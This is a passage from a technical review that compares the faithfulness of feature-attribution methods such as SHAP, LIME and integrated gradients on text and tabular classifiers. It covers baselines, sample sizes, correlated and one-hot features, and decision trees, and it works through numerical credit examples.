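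If this is right, other methods that delete words should do well too. Kroeger and colleagues didn't test any, but the DeepFaith study tested occlusion on full IMDb reviews. On one network, removing the tokens occlusion ranked highest lowered the predicted probability about as much as removing the top tokens from integrated gradients. On the other network, removing occlusion's top tokens lowered it more.

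A method that deletes words, as the test does, can still rank low. LIME does this, but it came last in the same study, where it used only ten altered copies of each review.

### What SHAP and integrated gradients cannot show

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP and integrated gradients can give a feature the same score in two models that respond in opposite ways to a small change in that feature. Using more samples would therefore not make SHAP reliable for small changes.

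Suppose a model uses only income, and an applicant with an income of 0.5 wants to know whether earning a little more would help. The table shows three possible models, each linear between the listed points. The second-to-last column gives the score from SHAP or integrated gradients with a baseline of 0, and the last column gives the plain gradient.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.4 | Output at 0.5 | Output at 0.6 | SHAP or integrated gradients | Plain gradient |
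|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −1 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |

A small rise in income would help the applicant under model A and hurt them under model B, yet income scores 0.4 under both. Under model C, the same rise would help as much as under A, but income scores zero. These scores don't track the effect of a small change because, with a single feature, completeness forces the score to equal the model's output at the input minus its output at the baseline. A model's behaviour near the applicant can therefore be held fixed while changes elsewhere in the model produce any score.

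The theorem extends this to models with many features. It applies to every method that is complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model adds up separate effects, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on that feature's effect. The theorem assumes that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood of interest, and that the set of possible models includes simple piecewise linear ones, as the set of neural networks does.

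The theorem limits how well anyone can guess, from the score alone, whether the output rises or falls near the input. The lowest chance of a correct guess among models whose output rises and the lowest among models whose output falls add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves. The same limit applies to guessing whether the model reacts to a feature at all. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero as evidence that an eligibility criterion had no effect.

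Plain gradients always pass this test if the change is small enough, but they can fail for larger changes. Potyka and colleagues give the example of a classifier that flags values far from zero. At −0.5 its output is 0.56. Raising the value to 0 lowers the output to 0.50, as the gradient predicts, but raising it to 1 increases the output to 0.73.

The theorem doesn't show that SHAP's scores are wrong. In the example, 0.4 is exactly how much income contributed relative to a baseline of 0. The theorem is also a worst-case result, and training may rarely produce models like B. Bilodeau and colleagues accept that the theorem doesn't settle how often it does, so they also tested trained networks.

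The experiments used five tabular datasets, including one of credit applications, and three image datasets. For each dataset, ten networks were trained and 20 test examples were explained. The tests then moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attribution scores predicted the direction in which the output changed, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME with Gaussian noise were sometimes much better on tabular data, but they also failed in many cases. On images, every method was close to random.

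The direction test may exaggerate the problem, because it treats a higher score as a sign that raising the feature raises the output. Even in a linear model where more income always raises the output, an applicant with below-average income gets a negative score for income when the baseline is the average. Integrated gradients generally did better with the lowest values as its baseline than with the averages, as one would expect if such sign reversals were part of the problem.

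Dividing each score by the feature's distance from the baseline would remove these reversals. OpenXAI in effect did this by running integrated gradients without multiplying by that distance, and the method then nearly matched plain gradients. The theorem still applies after the division, because models A and B would both still score 0.8. The division works only if the slopes along the line are similar to the slope at the input, which seems to have been true of most of OpenXAI's networks.

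Bilodeau and colleagues suggest querying the model directly to answer questions about small changes. Suppose a 5% change in one feature can move the output by at least 0.01, and the output never changes faster than the feature. By their formula, five random queries within that range would have a 92% chance of detecting the effect. The number of queries needed grows quickly if several features change together, and they estimate about 20,000 for ten features.

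### Results that don't fit

One exception is German Credit's neural network, where SHAP and gradient × input beat plain gradients on a small-noise test, perhaps by chance. The logistic regression result is also odd. Both groups of methods had the same PGI, even though noise in the columns with the largest coefficients should move a linear model's output most.

The way OpenXAI perturbs categories may be part of the reason. Most of German Credit's columns are one-hot, and the test occasionally flips these instead of adding noise. Flips and noise have the same average effect in a single column, but not in several. For two continuous columns with a slope of 1, the noise partly cancels and moves the output by 0.11 on average, while flips in two one-hot columns with the same slope move it by 0.15 to 0.16. SHAP with a reference of zero tends to favour one-hot columns that contain a 1, so it may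 have picked columns that score well on this test. This conjecture would account for both results.

The below-random scores of gradient-based methods on short reviews are harder to explain. A method that measures something different from the test should rank words less usefully, but not consistently worse than chance. One possible cause is the way the study added up the numbers in each embedding. Another is its treatment of signs. The text test counts a rise in probability the same as a fall, so if the study ranked words from most positive to most negative, it would have put a word with a strong effect against the class last.

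Tests that remove features from tables should favour methods that measure contributions, but integrated gradients had mixed results in Katakam's comparison, even with the multiplication. Retraining may have made the methods harder to tell apart.

The framework also can't explain why DeepLIFT leads on film reviews in EvalxNLP, because DeepLIFT is not a local function approximation. Han and colleagues exclude it because its scores depend on how a network computes its output. Two networks with the same output for every input can therefore get different DeepLIFT scores, which cannot happen with a method that only approximates the outputs.

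## How much do a method's settings change its faithfulness?

On text classifiers, changing a single setting can move a method from the best results to among the worst. The largest measured effect comes from the rule that combines the gradients for a word's embedding into one score, followed by the baseline for integrated gradients. Fewer measurements exist for tabular classifiers, but simple examples show that settings can also change which feature ranks first.

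The planted-shortcut test of Bastings and colleagues is the best source of numbers because it varies several settings on the same models. Its main measure is precision, the share of planted tokens that a method ranks at the top. The averages below cover three kinds of shortcut on SST-2 and IMDb: a single token, a token that counts only if another special token is present, and a pair of tokens whose order matters. A random ranking averages about 0.05. Each figure comes from one trained model, so small differences mean little.

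### Baselines for text

Here is the average precision of integrated gradients with different baselines, when it explains the logit.

| Baseline | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| Padding token | 0.37 | 0.85 |
| Mask token (BERT) or unknown-word token (LSTM) | 0.70 | 0.85 |

The choice of baseline changes the results a great deal for BERT but hardly at all for the LSTM. On IMDb with the single-token shortcut, BERT's planted token ranked 105th on average when the baseline was zero and first when it was the mask token. A baseline of padding tokens, the default in the ferret library, had the lowest average on BERT.

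With a baseline of zero and either 100 or 1,000 steps, integrated gradients had the same precision on BERT as gradient × input, which uses only the slope at the input. One possible reason is that BERT first rescales each token's embedding to a standard size. Shrinking an embedding would then change little until it was almost zero, so the extra points along the path would add no information. Bastings and colleagues did not test this explanation.

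### Baselines and background rows for tables

Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021), in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, compared six kinds of baseline on five tabular datasets, including COMPAS. They used integrated gradients and two related methods to explain small neural networks, and KernelSHAP to explain a support vector machine. They replaced the top-ranked features with random noise and measured how far the model's F1 score fell.

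Averages of training rows and noisy copies of the input generally worked well as baselines. Values drawn uniformly from each column's range and the row furthest from the input often did no better than a random baseline. Haug and colleagues suggest that such baselines may be unlike any real row. A constant baseline also did well, but they had rescaled the continuous columns to average zero, so a constant of zero was close to the average row. This result may not carry over to OpenXAI, where zero is the lowest value in each column.

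The best baseline also depends on the test. Bilodeau and colleagues generally got better results with a baseline of the lowest values than with a baseline of zeros when predicting the direction of small changes. But they point out that users can't know the right baseline in advance without strong knowledge of the data and the model.

*Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (2022) proposes, as a general rule, choosing a baseline where the model is least certain. In its tests on artificial tables where the correct scores were known, the error in the scores was lowest at about the baseline values where the model was most uncertain.

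A two-class model is least certain when its logit is 0, but many rows can have that logit. In the credit example, where the logit is 2a − b + 0.5c, the rows (0, 0, 0) and (0.5, 1, 0) both do. With (0, 0, 0) as the baseline, the applicant's scores are 1.10 for income, −0.90 for debt and 0.35 for credit history. With (0.5, 1, 0) as the baseline, they are 0.10, 0.10 and 0.35. This change of baseline moves the highest score from income to credit history and reverses the sign of debt's score.

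A zero baseline gives every zero in a table a contribution of zero, which is a problem when the table has many zeros. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) explains models whose input features are about 87% zeros, so it uses the average of 100 training rows as the baseline instead.

For SHAP, the background sample has the same role as the baseline. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) shows that SHAP with independent replacement is the average of many explanations, each measured from a single background row. Choosing different rows therefore changes what SHAP compares the input with.

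Suppose half the bank's past borrowers repaid and half defaulted. Those who repaid average 0.7 for income, 0.2 for debt and 0.15 for credit history, while those who defaulted average 0.3, 0.6 and 0.05. These are SHAP's scores for the same applicant and model.

| Background sample | Income | Debt | Credit history | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All borrowers | 0.10 | −0.50 | 0.30 | debt |
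| Borrowers who repaid | −0.30 | −0.70 | 0.275 | debt |
| Borrowers who defaulted | 0.50 | −0.30 | 0.325 | income |

Every row of the table is correct. Income counts against the applicant when they are compared with people who repaid, and in their favour when compared with people who defaulted. A bank that wants to tell rejected applicants how they differed from successful ones should use successful applicants as the background.

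### From embedding slopes to word scores

The largest effects come from how software combines the numbers in a word's embedding. Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, tested this on language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They explained a multilingual model's predictions for English sentences and their translations into four other languages, then matched the English words with their translations. They measured consistency by the rank correlation between the scores of matching words.

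| Method | Consistency, mean | Consistency, norm | Comprehensiveness, mean | Comprehensiveness, norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.06 | 0.72 | 0.295 | 0.315 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.304 | 0.310 |
| Plain gradients | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.308 | 0.316 |
| Layer activation | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.278 | 0.311 |

Replacing the mean with the norm raised the consistency of gradient × input from 0.06 to 0.72, but its comprehensiveness by only 0.02. Zaman and Belinkov argue that comprehensiveness can't separate the methods well because deleting words creates inputs unlike the training data.

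The consistency test may also exaggerate the benefit of the norm. Layer activation scored 0.70 without using the model's output, so a method can do well on this test by giving high scores to the same kinds of words in every language. LIME scored only 0.04. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) object in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* that a model may rely on different accidental patterns in different languages, in which case faithful explanations should differ.

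The planted shortcuts are better evidence because the important tokens are known. Switching from the signed mean to the norm raised the average precision of plain gradients from 0.41 to 0.97 on BERT and from 0.25 to 0.66 on the LSTM.

The mean's poor performance is more likely due to positive and negative slopes cancelling than to averaging so many numbers smoothing out the differences between words, as Atanasova and colleagues suggest. In the shortcut test, adding up absolute values did about as well as the norm, and for a given embedding size that sum ranks words in the same order as the mean of the absolute values. The mean and the norm were also equally consistent for Zaman and Belinkov's plain gradients, which used absolute values.

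Gradient-based methods may have scored below random on short reviews because Kroeger and colleagues summed the signed scores across each word's embedding. Atanasova and colleagues report a closely related comparison on sentiment data with BERT, using a faithfulness measure on which lower scores are better.

| Method | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 49.3 | 56.5 |
| Gradient × input, mean | 64.5 | 55.5 |
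| Gradient × input, norm | 50.2 | 37.0 |
| Plain gradients, norm | 49.1 | 39.3 |
| LIME | 59.0 | 42.2 |
| Occlusion | 69.0 | 52.2 |

On tweets, gradient × input did no better than random with the signed mean, but was the best method in the table with the norm. On film reviews, gradient × input with the signed mean did worse than random, but so did LIME and occlusion. Those two methods don't add up embedding values, so there must have been another cause as well. The test set also had only 199 film reviews, and results for gradient × input varied by about nine points between training runs.

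Signed sums are therefore a plausible reason why gradient-based methods failed to beat random scores on the short reviews. They are a weaker explanation for results below random, because even the signed mean of plain gradients was far better than random in the shortcut test. Kroeger and colleagues did not repeat their test with norms, so the explanation remains an inference.

A signed sum sometimes does better than the norm. On the LSTM, gradient × input with a signed sum averaged 0.81, while the norm of the plain gradient averaged 0.66. The norm also loses the sign. Madsen and colleagues note that papers often don't say whether their scores keep the sign, and readers may have to check the code.

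### LIME's kernel width, bins and samples

In theoretical work on LIME, Mardaoui and Garreau (for text) and Garreau and von Luxburg (for tabular data) distinguish two kinds of setting. The kernel width and bins determine the values LIME's scores converge to, and the number of samples determines how close a single run gets to those values.

The "not good" example shows the effect of the kernel width. If LIME uses each of the four possible texts once, its standard weighting formula for text gives these scores.

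| Kernel width | Score of "not" | Score of "good" |
|---|---|---|
| 25 (default) | −0.80 | −0.30 |
| 50 | −0.66 | −0.16 |
| 100 | −0.50 | 0.00 |
| Unlimited | −0.45 | +0.05 |

"Good" changes sign at a width of about 98, almost four times the default.

On tabular data, LIME's kernel can be too narrow to be useful. Pereira and colleagues used a width of 0.1. If LIME sorts values into bins, as it does by default, an altered row that differs from the original in just one column has a weight of less than one in a billion billion at that width, so the linear model has almost nothing to fit except the original row. With the default width for 13 columns, the same row would have a weight of 0.93.

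Binning can also change the ranking. Suppose the values in all three columns of the credit example are spread evenly from 0 to 1. With the default four bins, the scores are 0.33 for income, −0.50 for debt and 0.08 for credit history, so debt ranks first. With Gaussian noise and no bins, the scores are 2, −1 and 0.5, so income ranks first. Kroeger and colleagues turned binning off for their tables and did not test the method with it on.

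On text, LIME's PGI with 16 altered sentences was almost the same as with 1,000 on Yelp (0.380 against 0.382), but lower on Amazon (0.396 against 0.429) and much lower on IMDb (0.359 against 0.486). The standard errors are about 0.04, so only the IMDb gap is reasonably clear. Sixteen samples can be enough to find one or two words with large effects, but not to reliably estimate the scores of all the words in a sentence.

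On the planted shortcuts, LIME's average precision on BERT was 0.73 with 100 samples, 0.84 with 1,000 and 0.85 with 3,000. The biggest gain was for ordered pairs in IMDb reviews, where precision rose from 0.44 with 100 samples to 0.70 with 1,000. Using more than 1,000 samples made little difference at these text lengths. Guo and colleagues used ten samples for whole reviews, far fewer than any of these settings.

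The replacement for a deleted word also matters. With 3,000 samples, LIME averaged 0.85 on BERT when it used the unknown-word token, and 0.79 when it used the mask token or removed the word. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT handles the unknown-word token better because that token appeared during training on the classification task, while the mask token did not.

### KernelSHAP's samples and variation between runs

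When a table has more features, a fixed number of samples covers a smaller share of the possible feature subsets. In the experiments by Haug and colleagues, KernelSHAP's results were worse on a dataset with 100 features and worse still on one with 561, whichever baseline they used. They attribute this to too few samples. The datasets also differed in other ways (the wider one had six classes), so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of sample size.

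Using too few samples can't explain all of SHAP's weak results on tabular data. Kroeger and colleagues used 500 samples on recidivism data whose six features have only 64 possible subsets, and SHAP still scored below plain gradients. German Credit has 60 columns, so 500 samples cover only a tiny fraction of the possible subsets, and sampling error could be much larger.

Random sampling also makes scores vary between runs. Both Atanasova et al. and Zaman and Belinkov used a simpler way to estimate Shapley values, which adds the words in random orders and averages each word's effect on the output. In "not good", the correct score for "good" is +0.05, the average of +0.4 in one order and −0.3 in the other. About 38% of runs would give "good" a negative score with ten random orders, and about 7% would with 100. KernelSHAP samples subsets of words instead of orders, but its random error also shrinks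 roughly with the square root of the number of samples.

Drawing a new background sample adds more variation. If incomes in the credit example are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average of 100 random rows typically differs from the true average by about 0.03. The model multiplies income by 2, so income's SHAP score varies by about 0.06 between samples, while the score itself is only 0.10. With 200 rows, as Katakam used, the variation falls to 0.04. Fixing the background sample makes the score repeatable but doesn't remove that sample's error.

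Stability tests instead measure how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, ran such tests on rows from Adult, COMPAS and German Credit. No method was completely stable, and SmoothGrad did best on average. For LIME and SHAP, some of the change could come from new random draws and some from a real difference in the model's behaviour. Explaining the same row several times would show how much comes from the random draws.

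### Logit or probability

Switching from the logit to the probability doesn't change how plain gradients rank the features of a two-class model. In the shortcut test, the switch made almost no difference for plain gradients or gradient × input.

Integrated gradients is different because it averages slopes from many points along a path. The slope of the probability is the slope of the logit times p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a logit of 0 but only 0.0025 at a logit of 6. Explaining the probability therefore gives most weight to the part of the path where the model is uncertain. If the logit's slopes change along the path, the features can rank differently than they would if the method explained the logit.

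Integrated gradients had an average precision on BERT of 0.70 when explaining the logit and 0.51 when explaining the probability, using the mask baseline and 100 steps. With the zero baseline, the choice between logit and probability made no difference. On the LSTM with the unknown-word baseline, the average was 0.85 for the logit and 0.82 for the probability.

Integrated gradients can also need more steps when it explains the probability instead of the logit. For the shortcut in which a token counts only alongside another, raising the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 increased precision for BERT from 0.37 to 0.48 on SST-2 and from 0.34 to 0.47 on IMDb. Precision hardly changed for the logit. This may be because the probability rises over a short part of the path, where 100 steps provide too few points.

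Another option is to explain the loss, the error measure used in training, instead of the score of the predicted class. When Zaman and Belinkov made this change, consistency rose only from 0.06 to 0.08 for gradient × input using the mean, and fell from 0.61 to 0.56 for integrated gradients using the norm. These changes are small compared with the effect of replacing the mean with the norm.

Recent studies often explain the logit, the model's score before it is converted to a probability. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP* does so because the documentation of DeepSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for neural networks, describes it as more reliable on logits. The study also keeps the software's check that the attributions add up correctly turned on, and treats a failure as a bug.

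### Settings compared with methods

The next table ranks the settings by their effect on BERT in the shortcut test. Each cell gives the lowest and highest average precision when only that setting changes.

| Setting | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients: signed mean or norm | 0.41–0.97 | 0.25–0.66 |
| Integrated gradients: baseline | 0.37–0.70 | 0.84–0.85 |
| Integrated gradients: probability or logit | 0.51–0.70 | 0.82–0.85 |
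| LIME: 100 or 3,000 samples | 0.73–0.85 | 0.78–0.86 |
| LIME: replacement for deleted words | 0.79–0.85 | 0.83–0.86 |
| Integrated gradients: 100 or 1,000 steps, logit | 0.70–0.71 | 0.85 |

With the best of these settings, plain gradients average 0.97 on BERT, LIME 0.85 and integrated gradients 0.71, so the largest gap between methods is 0.26. Changing how plain gradients form a word score makes a difference of 0.56, more than twice that gap, and the choice of baseline for integrated gradients makes a difference of 0.33. On the LSTM, LIME averages 0.86, integrated gradients 0.85 and plain gradients 0.66. The rule for forming word scores again has about twice the effect of the largest gap between methods, while the other settings matter much less.

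The number of LIME samples matters less than the choice of method on the short IMDb reviews. Using 1,000 samples instead of 16 raised LIME's PGI by 0.13, but LIME's PGI was 0.27 higher than that of integrated gradients.

This ranking leaves out the background sample, kernel width, bins and KernelSHAP's sample size because there are no comparable measurements for them. In the credit example, though, changing either the background sample or the bins changes which feature ranks first.

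## Which properties of the data and the model make explanations less faithful?

Users can change a method's settings, but usually not the data or the model. Correlated features are a well-documented problem, and in one controlled comparison they affected the quality of explanations more than the choice of method did. Interactions between features also make explanations less faithful, especially LIME's. Explanations often score differently for different groups of people, though much of that difference may come from the models and the tests.

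### Correlated features

Suppose a bank's dataset has one column for owning a home (x₁) and one for paying property tax (x₂). Half the applicants have a 1 in both columns and half have a 0 in both. The next table shows a homeowner's SHAP scores under three models.

| Model | Independent replacement: x₁ | Independent replacement: x₂ | Conditional replacement: x₁ | Conditional replacement: x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
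| x₁ | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3x₁ − 2x₂ | 1.50 | −1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

All three models output 1 for every homeowner and 0 for everyone else. They differ only on rows that never occur. For someone who owns a home but pays no tax, the first model outputs 1, the second 0 and the third 3. Independent replacement creates such rows, so it gives the three models very different scores. Conditional replacement uses only rows that occur, so it gives all three models the same scores. In the first model, it assigns half the credit to a column that the model never uses.

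The dispute is whether a model's outputs on impossible rows are part of what the model does. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that they are, using the first model as an example. They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the model. Income and credit limit rise together among real applicants, but typing a new number into the income field leaves the credit-limit field unchanged. They conclude that to find the effect of one input, we should set it and draw the others from their usual distribution, a method called independent replacement. Their argument doesn't require knowing what causes what in the world.

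Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) argue in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* that v(S), the output when only the features in S are known, should be the best guess those features allow at the model's prediction. For example, if an applicant's income is known, the guess should use what it suggests about their credit limit. They warn that ignoring such information can give very wrong explanations, even of a linear model.

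Each team found its own version more accurate in experiments. Janzing and colleagues used linear models and took a feature's correct score to be its weight times the difference between its value and its average, which is exactly the score independent replacement gives for a linear model. Aas and colleagues took the conditional Shapley values as correct. In one simulation with three features, they raised the correlation from 0 to 0.98, and the original KernelSHAP did worse than all their conditional versions once the correlation passed 0.05. Neither result settles the dispute, because each team defined the correct scores according to its own side.

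Conditional SHAP can rank a feature the model doesn't use above the only one it does, even when the two are not perfectly correlated. Suppose a model's logit is twice the applicant's income, with all features measured in standard deviations from the average. The model doesn't use credit limit, which has a correlation of 0.8 with income. An applicant has an income of 1 and a credit limit of 1.5. If the relationship between the two features is linear, the expected logit is 2 × 0.8 × 1.5 = 2.4 given only the credit limit, and 2 given the income. If credit limit is added first, it gets 2.4 and income gets −0.4. If income is added first, it gets 2 and credit limit gets 0. SHAP averages the two orders, which gives 1.2 for credit limit and 0.8 for income.

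Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right choice depends on the purpose. In their first experiment, they used a logistic regression to predict defaults on loans from the lending site LendingClub. They ranked each applicant's features by SHAP score, then set up to ten of them to their averages, starting at the top. The predicted risk fell much more when the scores came from independent replacement. This result was almost guaranteed, because for a linear model a feature's independent score is exactly the change in log-odds from setting it to its average. The result is still relevant to a rejected applicant who wants to know what the bank's model responded to.

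Their second experiment used real measurements of gene activity in leukaemia patients, with a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They trained a lasso model, which tends to give nonzero weights to a few genes in each correlated group and zero weights to the rest. Conditional replacement recovered more of the 40 genes because it also assigned importance to genes with zero weight. Recovering more of these genes helps a biologist choose which ones to study, but it measures faithfulness to the data rather than to the model.

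Chen and colleagues also see a use for giving scores to features that the model does not receive. They trained a model of five-year mortality without body mass index, and conditional replacement still gave the index a score because the index correlates with features such as waist size. Similarly, conditional scores could reveal that a model indirectly relies on a sensitive characteristic that its developers had removed.

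If faithfulness means reflecting what the model does, Janzing and colleagues have the better argument, because a method that credits an unused column is wrong about the model. However, the scores of 1.50 and −1.00 that independent replacement gives in the example, though correct for the formula 3x₁ − 2x₂, describe its behaviour on applicants the bank will never see. A neural network's behaviour on such inputs may be partly an accident of training. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP use independent replacement by default, which can inflate the apparent importance of correlated features.

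Other versions try to avoid the choice. Sarpong and Commey describe one by Frye and colleagues that fills in missing features only with realistic combinations. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) measures a feature's total effect on the prediction, including its effect through other features, but the user has to know how the features cause one another.

In practice, the choice between independent and conditional replacement may hardly affect a faithfulness score. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, compared eight versions of SHAP on five datasets, including credit, home-equity and income data. They removed features in order of importance and measured how quickly the model became uncertain. Independent and conditional replacement both scored 0.16 on average, where lower is better, and all eight versions scored between 0.11 and 0.20. Conditional replacement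 produced explanations that spread importance over more features and changed more when the input changed slightly. Compared with no explanation, these explanations also made people reviewing cases more confident, but did not make their decisions more accurate.

Correlation can cause problems beyond the choice of replacement. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, made an uninformative feature correlate with the outcome in the test data only. They report that LIME and SHAP tended to credit such features in tables, images and text. Their measure is hard to interpret, though, because it penalises scores for rising and falling with the model's output, which faithful contributions should do.

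The most direct comparison between the effects of correlation and choice of method comes from a conference talk by Alkhonini and Fkih (2026), who tested five methods on artificial data with known answers. They found that correlation affected the quality of explanations more than the choice of method did. MAPLE, which like LIME fits a simple model near the input, did better than the SHAP-type methods when correlation was high. The published abstract gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear.

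LIME and SHAP rely on unrealistic inputs, which dishonest developers can exploit to hide a feature's influence, as Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) note in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*.

### One-hot and categorical features

A gradient describes how the output changes when an input changes slightly, but a one-hot column, such as one recording whether someone is a tenant, contains only 0 and 1. The training data therefore don't constrain the model's output between those values. For example, the functions z and z² are equal at 0 and 1, but their slopes are 1 and 0 at z = 0, and 1 and 2 at z = 1. Adding Gaussian noise to a one-hot column causes the same problem, because it also evaluates the model at values that never appear in the training data.

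A real change of category also changes two columns. When a tenant buys a home, "rent" goes from 1 to 0 and "own" from 0 to 1. Changing only one column creates an applicant with no housing status or with two.

Even a linear model's coefficients are partly arbitrary for such columns. Every applicant has exactly one 1 among the three housing columns, so adding 1 to each housing coefficient and subtracting 1 from the model's constant term doesn't change the prediction for any real applicant. The next table shows a tenant's SHAP scores before and after this shift, assuming that 70% of the background sample own their home, 20% rent and 10% live rent-free.

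| | Own | Rent | Free | Sum of SHAP scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0 | – |
| SHAP scores | −0.35 | −0.24 | 0 | −0.59 |
| Shifted weights | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1 | – |
| SHAP scores | −1.05 | 0.56 | −0.10 | −0.59 |

The score for renting changes sign, even though the two models treat every real applicant identically. Plain gradients would match each model's coefficients exactly. The sum of the SHAP scores stays the same, so a bank can avoid the problem in this case by reporting one score for housing.

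For nonlinear models, it is safer to replace all the columns that encode a category together while computing the scores. Otherwise, when SHAP keeps a tenant's "rent" value and takes "own" from the background sample, 70% of the resulting rows describe someone who both rents and owns. However, *MotionBench-XAI* (2026) points out that grouping features doesn't make the replacement values conditional on the features that are kept. A grouped version could still combine a student's age with a pensioner's employment history.

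SHAP may have done better than plain gradients on the German Credit neural network because of the data's one-hot columns. The test flips these columns, and SHAP measures the effect of a flip. But SHAP's lead could also be due to chance. Repeating the test with whole categories swapped, so that a tenant becomes an owner, would help show which is the case.

### Interactions and nonlinear models

One score per feature describes a model fully only if each feature has a separate, constant effect. Suppose the output is x₁x₂ + x₃, where the features are independent and average zero. At x₁ = 2, x₂ = 2 and x₃ = 1, the gradients are 2, 2 and 1. Raising x₁ increases the output when x₂ is positive and decreases it when x₂ is negative. Over the whole dataset these effects cancel, and the best-fitting linear model has coefficients of 0, 0 and 1. LIME's default settings for tables give substantial weight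 to points far from the one being explained, so it tends to rank x₃ first.

That probably explains much of LIME's drop in Katakam's tests on synthetic tabular data. The next table shows how many of the k features that mattered each method ranked in its top k.

| Rule behind the data | LIME | SHAP | Integrated gradients | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 92% | 80% | 69% | 64% |
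| Squares, sines and a product | 42% | 52% | 44% | 44% |
| Products of pairs | 37% | 48% | 46% | 47% |

The four methods' average score was 32 percentage points lower on the products of pairs than on the weighted sum. The best and worst methods differed by 27 points on the first table and by about ten on the other two, so on this measure the rule behind the data mattered more than the choice of method. A random ranking would score 30% on the products of pairs, where six of the 20 features are important. LIME did only a little better, while the other three methods got about one and a half times as many right as chance would. Some of the drop must come from the networks, though, since they also learned random noise in the labels.

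Saturation hides a feature's influence in a similar way. Katakam's networks gave their top class an average probability of about 0.98, and more than 0.93 even when they were wrong. A little noise barely changes such a high probability, whichever features it affects, so a noise test can hardly distinguish a good feature ranking from a bad one.

In text, negation makes words interact, because the effect of "good" depends on whether "not" comes before it. A 20-word sentence has 190 pairs of words that could interact, but an explanation gives only 20 scores, one per word. The closest evidence comes from the planted-shortcut test, in which LIME was less precise on BERT for ordered pairs of tokens in film reviews than on average. Planted pairs are simpler than real negation, so this result is only a rough guide.

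### Decision trees

A decision tree's output is constant between its thresholds. Suppose a tree outputs 1 if debt is above 0.6 and 0 otherwise, and two applicants have debts of 0.65 and 0.9. Debt alone determines both outputs, and SHAP gives it the same score for both. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 moves the first applicant below the threshold 31% of the time and the second 0.1%. LIME with the same noise gives debt a score of about 3.5 for the first applicant and 0.04 for the second. On trees, methods and tests that add small amounts of noise therefore mostly measure how close a row is to a threshold.

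Tests that replace features with their averages have a related weakness, because the output changes only if the average is on the other side of a threshold. Ralinirina and colleagues found that their XGBoost model's predictions changed by 38% whether they removed three features or 82, and this weakness is one possible reason. For their random forest, the change grew from 14% to 24%.

The model may have relied on only a few features, which may be all it needed to separate the classes in 208 training rows. This explanation is simpler than the researchers' explanation, overconfidence, which doesn't account for why three features are enough for the full effect. The average could also hide big differences between rows. If removal completely reversed the prediction for 11 or 12 of the 30 test rows and left the others unchanged, the average change would still be about 38%.

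They also trained a second XGBoost model with shallower trees and stronger penalties on complexity. Removing SHAP's top three features changed its predictions by 28.5%, and removing 82 changed them by 28.8%. This flat curve fits the simpler explanation, although the researchers say the second model was still very confident. Either way, the constant score is not evidence that the explanations were bad.

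Oddly, TreeSHAP also gave every feature a score of zero for some rows. The researchers' explanation is that no feature mattered because the model was already certain. But confidence alone can't make every score zero, because SHAP scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output. Either the output for the class they explained was almost equal to its average, or the positive and negative contributions must have cancelled within each feature.

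In this study, the type of model mattered more than the choice between SHAP and LIME for the tree models, but the choice of method mattered a great deal for the neural network.

### Number of features and length of text

An explanation has more chances to be wrong when there are more features. Suppose random error gives each irrelevant feature a 1% chance of outranking an important one. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one does is about 10% with ten irrelevant features and 63% with 100.

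Errors also tend to grow with the number of features, because a fixed number of queries has to determine more scores. Alkhonini and Fkih found that explanations got worse as they added features, that LIME's worsened the most, and that exact methods became infeasible beyond ten features.

Conditional SHAP must also estimate how the missing features depend on the known ones, which is difficult. Aas and colleagues estimated this from similar training rows, which worked very well when only a few features were known. When more features are known, few training rows resemble the applicant on all of them, and assuming a standard statistical distribution worked better. That assumption can be badly wrong for real credit data. A user with many correlated columns therefore has to choose between unrealistic rows and uncertain estimates.

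Text length affects LIME in particular. LIME is equally likely to delete any number of words, so about 50 of 1,000 altered copies of a sentence with 20 distinct words have exactly one word missing. Each word is therefore deleted alone two or three times on average. For a review with 200 distinct words, only about five copies have one word missing, so LIME never deletes most of the words alone and has to infer their effects from copies with more words missing.

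Integrated gradients doesn't need more passes for a longer text, so gradient-based methods should be more faithful than LIME on long reviews unless the user runs LIME with many more samples. The sentiment results fit this, but those studies also used different classifiers and numbers of samples, so we can't tell from them how much length mattered.

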